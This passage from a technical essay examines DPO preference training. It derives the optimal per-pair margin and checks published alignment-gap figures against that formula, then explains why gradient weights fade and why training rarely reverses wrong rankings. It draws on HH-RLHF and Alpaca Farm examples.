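which is the total probability that equivalent wordings take from the listed options. Competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. A multiple-choice test with short answers can meet this condition. A preference pair with long responses almost never can. In the worked pair, both responses had such tiny probabilities that nearly all the probability was on other strings.

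How often competition causes mistakes is less clear. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect, so that the model scored the same sentence after different prompts. This meant no alternative wordings could compete. Accuracy under plain probability scoring rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. The largest change was 4 points. The answers were short, though, and long responses leave much more room for competition.

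Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording that is rare in general by dividing an answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. DPO's implicit reward similarly compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference model's. Unusual wording lowers both probabilities, so much of its effect cancels. This objection therefore applies less to reward accuracy than to ranking accuracy.

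A model's responses can become much shorter while its ranking accuracy barely changes. Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO on SHP, with and without the pairs in which one response was more than twice as long as the other. Removing those pairs cut the average length of the model's own responses from 108.8 words to 56.6, but reduced ranking accuracy on the test set by only 0.11%.

The objection is convincing if ranking accuracy is meant to measure quality, but Chen and colleagues use it only to diagnose the training algorithm. They acknowledge that a model could rank pairs very well and still write poor text. The diagnostic is reasonable because DPO training is meant to raise the probability of one string in each pair relative to the other. The loss uses the probabilities of those two exact strings and gives no direct credit for other good wordings.

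Competition from other wordings also does not explain every wrong ranking. Under DPO's optimal policy, the ratio between two responses' probabilities depends only on their ratio under the reference model, the difference in their rewards and $\beta$. Other wordings affect that ratio only through the reference model's starting probabilities. The objective therefore has a definite target for each pair, and Chen and colleagues can compare a trained model's ranking with it.

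## How accurately the optimal policy would rank

A policy that optimised the DPO objective perfectly could still rank some pairs wrongly. Theorem 3.1 in Chen and colleagues' paper gives a formula for that policy's margin on any pair. It depends on the reference margin, beta and the share of raters who prefer the chosen response.

### The optimal margin for one pair

Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$, counted over the whole population of raters and not just a sample. Imagine that a very large number of raters vote on the pair and that every vote goes into the training data. Write $m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$ for the reward margin. A vote for $y^+$ adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss. A vote for $y^-$ swaps the two responses, which flips the sign of the reward margin, so it adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss per vote is

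$$L(m)=-\alpha\log\sigma(m)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(m)-1$, and the derivative of $-\log\sigma(-m)$ is $\sigma(m)$. Weighting them by the two vote shares gives

$$L'(m)=\alpha\big(\sigma(m)-1\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(m)-\alpha$$

This is zero when $\sigma(m)=\alpha$, so at the optimum the implicit rewards predict the vote exactly. The second derivative, $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, is always positive, so there is no other minimum. Solving for $m$ gives $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, the log-odds of the vote. Putting the definition of $m$ back in and dividing by $\beta$ gives the optimal policy margin:

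$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Chen and colleagues write this as a ratio of probabilities, and taking logarithms gives the form used here. They also derive it for RLHF. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a margin equal to the reference margin plus $1/\beta$ times the reward difference, and under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference equals the log-odds of the vote.

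The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data contain the true vote shares, and that the policy is flexible enough to reach the required margin on every pair.

If most raters prefer the chosen response, the log-odds are positive, so the optimal policy never spoils a pair that the reference model ranked correctly. It corrects a wrongly ranked pair only if the majority is large enough, namely if

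$$\alpha>\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

### The worked pair at different settings

In the earlier worked pair, the reference margin was −20 and beta was 0.1, so the threshold is $\sigma(2)$, or about 88%. The table shows the optimal policy's margin for several vote shares and values of beta.

| Share preferring the chosen response | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 1 | Beta 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
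| 51% | −16.0 | −19.6 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| 75% | +89.9 | −9.0 | −18.9 | −19.9 |
| 90% | +199.7 | +2.0 | −17.8 | −19.8 |
| 99.9% | +670.7 | +49.1 | −13.1 | −19.3 |

When beta is 0.1, the optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly with a 75% majority but ranks it correctly with a 90% majority. When beta is 1, it ranks the pair wrongly with either majority, and would rank it correctly only if fewer than one in about 485 million raters dissented.

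In the original example, training ended with a reward margin of 1 and a policy margin of −10. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 73%, this result is optimal if that share of raters prefers the chosen response. Further training on the true votes would then leave the pair wrongly ranked.

The VPN pair is a more extreme case, with a reference margin of −457.6. At a beta of 0.1, a 99.9% majority would raise the margin by only 69. A perfectly optimised policy would still assign a far higher probability to "You're welcome." than to the long reply.

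Chen and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that DPO directly optimises for ranking accuracy, but the theorem supports only the weaker claim that DPO optimises towards a particular margin on each pair. That margin can be negative.

### The published alignment gap

Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset for which $\Delta^*$ is positive. It can be computed from the reference model, beta and the votes, without training a model. The public code from Chen and colleagues takes the reference model as input. The alignment gap is the idealized accuracy minus the trained model's accuracy.

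Few datasets include the votes, so Chen and colleagues used the Alpaca Farm validation set, where four people rated each pair. Without ties, every pair has a vote of 3–1 or 4–0. A 4–0 vote would make the log-odds infinite, so they added 0.001 to the losing response's share, making the majority about 99.9%. They didn't know every model's beta, so they tried 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 and reported the minimum, median and maximum accuracy.

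| Model and scoring | Measured | Idealized, minimum | Idealized, median | Idealized, maximum | Median minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, summed | 42% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 57 points |
| Tulu 2, summed | 42% | 91% | 99% | 100% | 57 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summed | 40% | 91% | 99% | 100% | 59 points |
| Gemma-7B-IT, summed | 40% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 53 points |
| Zephyr, normalised | 54% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 44 points |
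| Tulu 2, normalised | 53% | 87% | 97% | 100% | 44 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, normalised | 53% | 87% | 97% | 100% | 44 points |
| Gemma-7B-IT, normalised | 54% | 73% | 73% | 97% | 19 points |

Chen and colleagues measure the alignment gap from the median and get a range of 19 to 59 percentage points. The smallest gap is Gemma's with length normalisation, and the largest is Llama's without it. (The measured figures for Gemma-7B-IT look like a small slip. The survey's full results give it 55.6% and 39.1%, while 54% and 40% match the pretrained Gemma-7B. Using the former would reduce the smallest gap to about 17 points.)

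Under the formula, a larger beta shrinks every shift towards the majority's choice, so a pair ranked correctly at a large beta is also ranked correctly at a smaller one. Idealized accuracy therefore never rises as beta increases, so the minimum is for beta 10, the median for beta 1 and the maximum for beta 0.01. The gaps of 19 to 59 points are for a beta of 1, ten times the usual DPO default.

### Checking the figures against the formula

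At a beta of 10, a 4–0 vote moves the margin by $\log(999)/10$, or 0.69 nats, and a 3–1 vote moves it by 0.11. The first shift only doubles the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, and the second raises that ratio by about 12%.

The reference models for Zephyr, Tulu 2 and Llama-2-7B-Chat rank between 41.5% and 42.1% of these pairs correctly without length normalisation. Yet the lowest idealized accuracy in the table for each model is 90% or 91%. To get from 42% to 90%, the optimal policy would have to correct 48 of every 100 pairs with shifts of at most 0.69 nats. In all 48 pairs, the reference model would have to assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, but no more than twice as high.

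Margins between whole responses are rarely that small. Even "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" differed by about 4 nats in the earlier GPT-3 example. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 46.7 nats for the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback.

This rough calculation applies the formula to margins like these, assuming they follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, centred so that the reference model ranks 42% of pairs correctly. The last two columns give the idealized accuracy if every vote were 3–1 and if every vote were 4–0. A real mixture would fall between them.

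| Beta | Shift from a 3–1 vote | Shift from a 4–0 vote | Accuracy if all 3–1 | Accuracy if all 4–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats | 691 nats | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 11 nats | 69 nats | 51% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1 nats | 6.9 nats | 43% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.22 nats | 1.4 nats | 42% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.11 nats | 0.69 nats | 42% | 43% |

The Alpaca Farm responses may well have a smaller spread, since they come from different models and prompts. But even if every vote were unanimous, the formula would give 90% at a beta of 10 only if the standard deviation were below about 0.47 nats.

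Chen and colleagues' appendix on the calculation gives the five beta values and the 0.001 adjustment, but neither these nor the usage instructions for their code explain the high minimum. In a second version of the table, which includes tied pairs, measured accuracy without normalisation is about 5 or 6 points lower, but oddly, every idealized figure is the same. On a tied pair the log-odds are zero, so the optimal policy keeps the reference margin. Adding such pairs would normally change at least some of the idealized figures.

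So the summed figures don't seem to follow from the formula and settings in the paper. The cause isn't clear from the arithmetic. It could be a different range of beta values, a difference between the code and the text, or something else. The discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem or the measured accuracies.

It does make the size of the gap uncertain. In the rough calculation, a model with a measured accuracy of 42% has a gap of at most about 1 point at a beta of 10 and 6 points at a beta of 1. The gap is between 9 and 48 points at a beta of 0.1, and more than 55 at 0.01. A large gap is therefore plausible for models trained with a small beta, but the published figure of 59 points should be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

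The 0.001 adjustment also matters, especially at a beta of 0.1. It treats a 4–0 vote as a 99.9% majority, but four matching votes are weak evidence of a majority that large. If the true share were 84%, four raters would all choose the preferred response about half the time. An 84% majority shifts the margin by 17 nats instead of 69. In the rough calculation, this reduces the accuracy for 4–0 votes from 90% to 56%.

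The length-normalised figures have a different problem. Chen and colleagues calculate them by putting length-normalised likelihoods into the same formula, which adds the full shift to a difference between per-token averages. But the shift applies to the total log-probability. If both responses have 100 tokens, a shift of 0.69 in the total margin changes the difference between the averages by only 0.0069. Adding the full 0.69 makes a wrong ranking much easier to reverse, so a minimum of 86% or 87% is less surprising here. However, these figures aren't the length-normalised accuracy of the policy that optimises DPO. That policy must rank two responses of equal length the same way whether their log-probabilities are summed or averaged.

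### Fitting the recorded labels exactly

The optimum in the theorem uses true vote shares, but most datasets record only one label per pair. The loss for such a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the reward margin $m$ rises, however large $m$ gets. A model that could adjust every pair separately would therefore push all the reward margins up without limit. Each reference margin is fixed, so every policy margin would eventually become positive. This model would rank every training pair correctly, whatever the beta or reference model, unless the same pair appeared with opposite labels.

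Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's vote as proof that everyone agrees. If all raters preferred one response, an infinite probability ratio would be optimal. With only one vote, the true share of raters who prefer that response needs a better estimate, for example from more votes.

Real training can resemble either case. Suppose a dataset contains 100 almost identical pairs, with 75 labels favouring one kind of response and 25 favouring the other. A model that cannot tell the pairs apart minimises its loss at the margin that corresponds to a 75% majority, while a model that memorises each pair can rank all 100 as labelled. The GPT-2 Medium run on 100 HH-RLHF pairs looks more like memorisation, since its average policy margin was still growing after hundreds of passes.

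If the target is an exact fit to the labels, every wrongly ranked training pair means that training is incomplete. The alignment gap instead uses the optimum for the true vote shares as its target, and that optimum itself ranks some pairs wrongly.

Single labels also limit how accurate a sensible model can be. If 75% of raters prefer one response, about a quarter of single-rater labels will mark the other as chosen, so a model that always ranks the majority's choice higher would score only about 75% on such pairs. In the Alpaca Farm annotations, a single rater agreed with the majority 65.7% of the time. If the HH-RLHF raters agreed about as often, the same model would score only around two-thirds on that dataset. The measured accuracies of about 46% are still low, but they should not be judged against 100%.

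### When the optimal policy prefers the rejected response

Yang and colleagues start from the same optimum but write it with the true reward difference, $\Delta r=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$, in place of the log-odds. The optimal policy fails to prefer the chosen response when

$$\Delta_{\text{ref}}\le-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

The responses are equally likely when the two sides are equal, and otherwise the rejected one is more likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this condition holds for exactly the pairs that count as wrong in Chen and colleagues' idealized accuracy.

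Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs met the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, which corresponds to an idealized accuracy of 54.5%. The Alpaca Farm table implies an idealized accuracy of at least 99% at the same beta for three of its four models without length normalisation. The datasets and models differ, but this is a very large gap between two applications of the same formula.

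The 45.5% figure may be too high. The average shift, $\Delta r/\beta$, was only 0.20 nats, so the average reward difference was 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, that means only 50.5% of raters prefer the chosen response. If the rewards came from a scoring model whose scale is too narrow, the shifts would be too small, which would inflate the figure. If 75% of raters preferred the chosen response in every pair, the figure would fall to about 37% under the same bell-curve assumption as before, so the optimal policy would still rank more than a third of the pairs wrongly.

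Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then checked its margins on the original pairs.

| Share of data used | Negative reference margin | Optimal policy also fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 56.8% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

Even perfect optimisation would correct the ranking of at most an estimated 0.3% of the pairs. The small rewards partly explain this, but the table also shows that the optimal ranking can closely follow the reference model's.

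### Do DPO and RLHF have different optima?

Yang and colleagues also claim that if any pair in the dataset meets the condition, DPO and RLHF have fundamentally different objectives. But their own appendix gives the same formula for the optimal margin under both methods, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta r/\beta$, and it holds whether the margin is positive or negative.

The disagreement comes from the labels. In trying to prove that the RLHF optimum does not minimise the DPO loss, Yang and colleagues raise its margin slightly on a pair that meets the condition and find that the loss falls. Their calculation counts the votes for the chosen response but not those for the other one.

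The worked pair shows the effect. With a 75% majority and a beta of 0.1, the optimal policy margin is about −9, where the reward margin is 1.10. Now raise the policy margin to zero, which takes the reward margin to 2:

| Loss | Policy margin −9 | Policy margin 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only votes for the chosen response | 0.288 | 0.127 |
| Counting all votes in their true proportions | 0.562 | 0.627 |

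The loss falls if every label favours the chosen response, but rises if a quarter of the labels favour the other. With the true proportions, the margin of −9 is optimal for DPO as well as RLHF.

The same argument would also apply to a pair that does not meet the condition. If the RLHF optimum has a margin of +2 and every label favours the chosen response, raising the margin to +3 still lowers the loss. With such labels, DPO has no finite optimum on any pair, so it differs from RLHF with the true reward on every pair. If the labels instead match the true vote shares, the two optima are the same on every pair. The condition does not determine whether they agree in either case.

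RLHF also has better information than DPO if it uses the true reward while DPO uses single labels. In practice, RLHF developers fit the reward model to the same labels, with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$. As with DPO, an exact fit would push the reward difference, and therefore the RLHF policy's margin, towards infinity.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum can rank the rejected response higher, and describe this as the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference model. The same description fits DPO's optimum on the true votes. They also argue that DPO training can stall at a negative margin. This argument is about how training proceeds and does not depend on the two optima being different.

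## Why training rarely reverses a wrong ranking

A DPO run starts with each pair's policy margin equal to its reference margin and usually lasts one to three passes over the data. A wrong ranking reverses only if the margin rises above zero in that time. Most wrong rankings don't reverse, partly because many of their margins start far below zero and partly because the gradient on a pair weakens as its margin grows.

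### The loss a pair has to reach

Chen and colleagues work out exactly how low a pair's loss must be for its ranking to be correct. By their Theorem 4.1, the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

The proof is short. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$ is the reward margin. If the policy margin $\Delta_\theta$ is exactly zero, then $m=-\beta\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Since $-\log\sigma(m)$ always falls as $m$ rises, a policy margin above zero gives a smaller loss and one below zero gives a larger loss. (Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct, so equality is allowed.)

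The table gives this threshold for several reference margins, with a beta of 0.1.

| Reference margin | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| −10 | 0.313 |
| −20 | 0.127 |
| −50 | 0.0067 |
| −100 | 0.000045 |

In the worked pair, the reference margin was −20. Training lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.313, which is two-thirds of the way to 0.127, the loss at which the margin reaches zero. But the margin rose only to −10, half of the increase needed.

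Two pairs with the same loss can have opposite rankings. A pair with a reference margin of +20 stays correctly ranked until its loss exceeds 2.127, so a pair with a loss of 2 can be ranked correctly while another with a loss of 0.2 is ranked wrongly. If half the pairs in a dataset start at +20 and half at −20, and training raises every margin by 10, the average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 but ranking accuracy stays at 50%.

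Chen and colleagues prove that a loss of up to 0.6 guarantees a correct ranking if the reference model already ranked the pair correctly. But they call the result "somewhat moot" because real reference models rank so many pairs wrongly.

They conclude from the theorem that even mild errors in the reference model can be virtually impossible for DPO to correct, but that depends on beta. At a beta of 10, correcting a reference margin of −1 requires the loss to fall to 0.000045. At the usual 0.1, correcting even a margin of −10 requires a loss of only 0.313. The tiny thresholds lower in the table are also easier to reach than they look, because the loss curve flattens out. A loss of 0.0067 means only that the margin has grown by 50. Whether training can produce that much growth depends on the gradient.

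### How the gradient weight shrinks

Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta\Delta_\theta$, is the direction in parameter space that raises the policy margin fastest. The middle factor is the gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1 that differs between pairs and scales each pair's contribution to the update. The beta in front is the same for all pairs, and an optimiser such as RMSProp, which Chen and colleagues used for DPO, largely cancels such a common factor.

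At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 1/2. The weight falls to 0.269 when the reward margin reaches 1, to 0.119 at 2 and to 0.0067 at 5. It depends only on how much the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses has grown since training began. With a beta of 0.1, a pair whose log-probability margin has gone from −20 to −10 has a weight of 0.269, and so does a pair that has gone from +5 to +15, even though the model still ranks the first pair wrongly and ranked the second correctly from the start.

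Yuan and colleagues call it *premature satisfaction* when the gradient on a pair fades while the policy still ranks the rejected response higher. In their example, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The gradient weight has already dropped to 0.119, although the rejected response is still about 2.7 times more likely than the chosen one.

Their example uses a beta of 1. With the usual 0.1, the same two margins give a weight of 0.450, only slightly below the initial 0.5. The worked pair also reaches a weight of 0.119, but only when its policy margin reaches zero. The weight is still close to 1/2 when the policy margin passes the reference margin, and the gradient shrinks exponentially only once the reward margin is large. Yuan and colleagues describe the exponential shrinking as starting at the earlier point. At a beta of 0.1, premature satisfaction hinders a pair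 slightly if its policy margin starts 10 nats below zero and severely if it starts 50 nats below.

Even a better reference model can rank many training pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues say their theorem is a reason to start from a better one, but the SimPO-trained Llama-3-8B model that Yuan and colleagues measured on UltraFeedback had negative margins on about 45% of the training pairs. All of these pairs are exposed to premature satisfaction, but DPO may still correct some of them, because their margins may be so close to zero that a little training would reverse them.

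The fading weight can also be useful. If a rater or scoring model picked the worse response by mistake, a reference model that disagrees with the label is right, and a weak gradient limits how much the policy learns from the mistake. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their variant of DPO, which keeps the gradient strong on such pairs, may amplify bad labels. Calling the fading "premature" assumes that the label is correct and that the policy should follow it past zero.

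### Slow progress or a trap?

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that DPO can trap a policy at a negative margin. They define an "undesirable solution space" as the set of policies whose margin on a pair is above the reference margin but below zero. Such a policy has a lower loss than the reference model but still ranks the rejected response higher. They argue that the gradient becomes so weak as the margin approaches zero that the policy may never leave this space.

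How long it would take can be estimated for a single pair. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, a study of which rejected responses make the best training data, analyse DPO with a linearised model. This treats each response's log-probability gradient as fixed at its starting value, so only the gradient weight changes during training. Applied to one pair with small, equal steps, it gives a reward margin that grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Solving for the time needed to reach a reward margin of $m$ gives

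$$t\;\propto\;m+e^{m}-1$$

The table applies this formula with a beta of 0.1. The last column compares each pair with one that starts at −10.

| Reference margin | Gradient weight when the policy margin reaches zero | Relative training time to get there |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.269 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.119 | 3.1 |
| −50 | 0.0067 | 56 |
| −100 | 0.000045 | 8,100 |

If the weight stayed constant, the times would be 1, 2, 5 and 10. The fading weight turns a tenfold difference in distance into an 8,100-fold difference in time. But every time in the table is finite, and the margin keeps rising without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Yang and colleagues agree in an appendix that the loss always pushes the margin upwards, which contradicts a literal reading of "trapped".

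The weight depends on a pair's distance from the reference margin, not on how close the pair is to zero. A pair that starts at −100 has a weight of only 0.0067 by the time it reaches −50, so it slows down long before it gets to zero. A pair that starts at −1 still has a weight of 0.475 when it crosses zero. Every pair that goes from wrong to right has to pass through the "undesirable" region, so finding a pair there in the middle of a run is not a sign of failure.

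Yang and colleagues tracked the share of training pairs in this region during DPO runs that started from their deliberately worsened reference models. The share is zero at first, because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. It rises as margins improve, then falls as some margins cross zero. They report that many pairs stayed in the region under DPO, while their method moved most of them out. This supports the claim that DPO is slow on such pairs, but one cannot tell from a run of fixed length whether a margin is growing slowly or not at all. Longer runs can settle this, and in the GPT-2 Medium experiment on 100 pairs, the average margin was still growing after hundreds of passes.

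Training can also stop at a negative margin for other reasons. If raters disagree and the data contain their votes in the true proportions, the opposing gradients cancel at the optimal margin, which may be below zero. Developers also commonly lower the learning rate towards zero during a run, which ends progress on every pair regardless of its weight.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, has a stopping point built into its loss:

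$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The IPO loss is zero when the margin has grown by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where developers choose $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is a growth of 5 nats. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference margin is below $-1/(2\tau)$, a policy with zero IPO loss must rank the pair wrongly. Further growth would raise the IPO loss, though it would still lower the DPO loss very slowly.

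### Training runs on HH-RLHF

Chen and colleagues looked for these effects in their own training runs. They applied SFT and then DPO to GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. They also tried betas from 0.01 to 10 for the two smaller models, but fixed beta at 0.1 for Llama 2. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five passes over the data, and Llama 2 for only one because of the compute it required.

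To follow individual rankings, they took a random sample of 1,000 training pairs and sorted it into four groups at each point in a run:

- correct under both the reference model and the current policy
- correct under the reference model, wrong under the policy
- wrong under the reference model, correct under the policy
- wrong under both.

A pair that goes from correct to wrong must have lost margin, so its loss is above 0.693. In every other group, the average loss fell steadily during training and the average reward margin rose. This includes the pairs that were wrong under both models, whose loss fell without correcting their ranking, as the theorem allows.

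Chen and colleagues compared the groups at the point of lowest validation loss, where the loss on held-out pairs stops falling and the model begins to overfit. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had reversed fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by that point. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only when the model was far into overfitting.

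The pretrained Pythia 2.8B ranks 46.6% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly, and SFT barely changes ranking accuracy. If about 53% of pairs were wrong when DPO began, correcting a tenth of them would raise accuracy by at most about 5 points. Any pairs that went from correct to wrong would reduce that gain.

Chen and colleagues also plotted each pair's loss at this checkpoint against its reference margin. Across the models and seeds, the pairs that the trained policies ranked correctly tended to be those that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

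Training can leave most wrong rankings in place even when the gradient is not especially weak. Suppose reference margins follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 46.7 nats that Yang and colleagues measured on another dataset, centred so that 46% of pairs are ranked correctly. If training with a beta of 0.1 raised every margin by 6 nats, the loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.437, which would look like good progress in a training log, but only 9.5% of the wrong rankings would reverse. Reversing half of them would take a rise of about 33 nats, which would lower the loss to about 0.035. HH-RLHF margins may have a different spread, but if it is similar, most wrong pairs start too far below zero for a modest rise to reverse them.

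The timing of the checkpoint also makes the result less surprising. In most of the GPT-2 and Pythia runs, validation loss was lowest at the end of the first pass, when each training pair had contributed to only one update. The model still misranked pairs it had trained on, but it had had little chance to learn them individually.

Chen and colleagues blame the DPO objective, which they call badly suited to high ranking accuracy. Noisy labels could also explain the results. A model can match an idiosyncratic label only by memorising the pair, which would raise both validation loss and ranking accuracy on the training data. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and all nine runs used the same dataset, whose labels mostly come from a single rater.

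### Hard pairs and easy pairs

By the theorem, the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses are enough to identify the hard pairs before training. Chen and colleagues list nine examples from HH-RLHF, with reference margins from Pythia 2.8B. The loss in the table is the average over three training runs, each measured at the point of lowest validation loss.

| Subject of the conversation | Reference margin | Loss after training | Description by Chen and colleagues |
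|---|---|---|---|
| VPN services | −457.6 | 3.05 | Hard to learn |
| Bath toys | −423.4 | 2.2 | Hard to learn |
| Brainwashing | −418.7 | 0.95 | Hard to learn |
| Receptionist's skills | −0.45 | 0.16 | Easy to reverse |
| Holidays in Austria | −0.28 | 0.19 | Easy to reverse |
| Damaging a piano | −0.26 | 0.86 | Easy to reverse |
| Margot Robbie films | +522.5 | 0.003 | Easy to learn |
| Fondant icing | +562.1 | 0.052 | Easy to learn |
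| Twice-baked potatoes | +675.9 | 0.16 | Easy to learn |

The "easy to learn" pairs needed no correction because the reference model already ranked them correctly. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on the VPN pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to reverse its ranking. In the brainwashing pair, the user asks for real-world examples, and the chosen response is a long answer that begins with the novel *1984*. The rejected response opens with "Oh, I think I understand."

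All three hard pairs ended with an average loss above 0.693, so for each pair, at least one of the three runs must have left the margin lower than it was under the reference model.

In the pairs that are easy to reverse, the two responses start out almost equally likely. With a beta of 0.1, the ranking of the Austria and receptionist pairs reverses once the loss falls to just under 0.68. Their average losses over the three runs are so low that every run must have reached this threshold and reversed the ranking. For Austria, the chosen response is "Possibly", followed by an offer to ask some questions, while the rejected one repeats the user's question. Both receptionist responses recommend organisation and attention to detail, so a pair can be easy to reverse even when its responses are similar.

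The piano pair stayed wrong in at least one run, because its average loss of 0.86 is above any possible threshold for a pair that starts out wrong. In this pair, the user wants to put heavy things inside a piano. The chosen response jokes about a "dumpster fire piano", and the rejected one warns that large objects could cause damage. Many people would prefer the warning. Chen and colleagues note that the chosen response in their easy examples is generally clearly better, so ambiguous labels may partly explain why other pairs are hard.

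Some of the published margins for the easy pairs don't fit the printed text. In the potato pair, the rejected response is "What is a twice-baked potato?", which is fewer than ten tokens long. A margin of +675.9 would require that sentence to have a log-probability of −675.9 or lower, which averages below −60 nats per token. A uniform guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give each token a log-probability of about −10.8 nats. The fondant and Margot Robbie pairs have the same problem to a lesser degree. Either the table omits part of the text or the margins are wrong. The hard pairs, whose chosen responses are a hundred words or more, don't have this problem.

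The VPN pair's margin fell during training even though the pair's own gradient was pushing it up harder than at the start. The gradient weight equals $1-e^{-\text{loss}}$, so the pair's loss of 3.05 gives a weight of 0.95, nearly double its starting value. Premature satisfaction therefore cannot explain the result. The drop must come from updates on other pairs, which change the same parameters.

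### How both responses can lose probability

Updates often make the chosen and the rejected response less likely at the same time, because their gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ overlap. As noted earlier, a small step on a pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-$. On the same scale, the other changes are

$$\text{rejected: }g^+\!\cdot g^- -\|g^-\|^2\qquad\text{margin: }\|g^+-g^-\|^2$$

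The change in the margin is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, but either response's log-probability can rise or fall. Suppose $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6. The chosen response's log-probability falls by 0.6 and the rejected one's by 2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8 while both responses become less likely.

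The chosen response can lose probability in this way only if the rejected response has the larger gradient. SFT on the chosen responses could contribute to this, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as the token becomes more probable. A model that has already learned the chosen text will therefore tend to have a smaller gradient on it.

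*Rethinking DPO* attributes the fall in the chosen response's probability to the shape of the loss. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the chosen one's log-probability can rise by at most 0.92 nats, while the rejected one's can fall without limit. This holds for short answers, but the cap matters little for a response with a log-probability of −120, which can rise by 120 nats. The shape of the loss also cannot cause the fall alone, because in a model with a separate adjustable score for each response, a small DPO step on one pair would always raise the chosen response's probability.

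*Rethinking DPO* shows the fall in a real language model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters trained for 100 passes on a random 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 pairs. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, and the rejected one fell faster. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training, because the learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times higher than for Zephyr, and each configuration had only one run. The direction of the effect matches the GPT-2 Medium run on 100 pairs.

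The lost probability has to go to other responses. In a toy version with four prompts and four possible answers each, *Rethinking DPO* found that DPO failed to suppress some answers that appeared in no training pair. The evidence for the Qwen model is less direct. The combined probability of the two responses in a pair declined during training, which the paper takes as a sign that probability moved to responses unlike the training data. But two specific long responses have a negligible share of the total probability to begin with, so their decline matters only if similar responses also decline. The paper considers this likely but did not measure it.

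Training can reverse a wrong ranking even if both probabilities fall, because the ranking depends only on the difference between them. If training lowered the log-probability of the worked pair's chosen response from −120 to −135 and that of its rejected response from −100 to −140, the policy margin would be +5 and the loss 0.079, under the threshold of 0.127. The ranking would then be correct, although the model would be about 3 million times less likely to write the chosen response than before.

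However, when the fall spreads across pairs, it can work against long chosen responses. If updates from the rest of the dataset lower the log-probability of most text by a similar amount per token, a long response loses more in total than a short one. This may have happened to the VPN pair. At a beta of 0.1, its loss of 3.05 means the margin fell by about 30 nats. The chosen response has about 150 words and the rejected one has two, so a general decline of only 0.2 nats per word would be enough to cause this.

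## Reward accuracy in training logs as a guide to win rate

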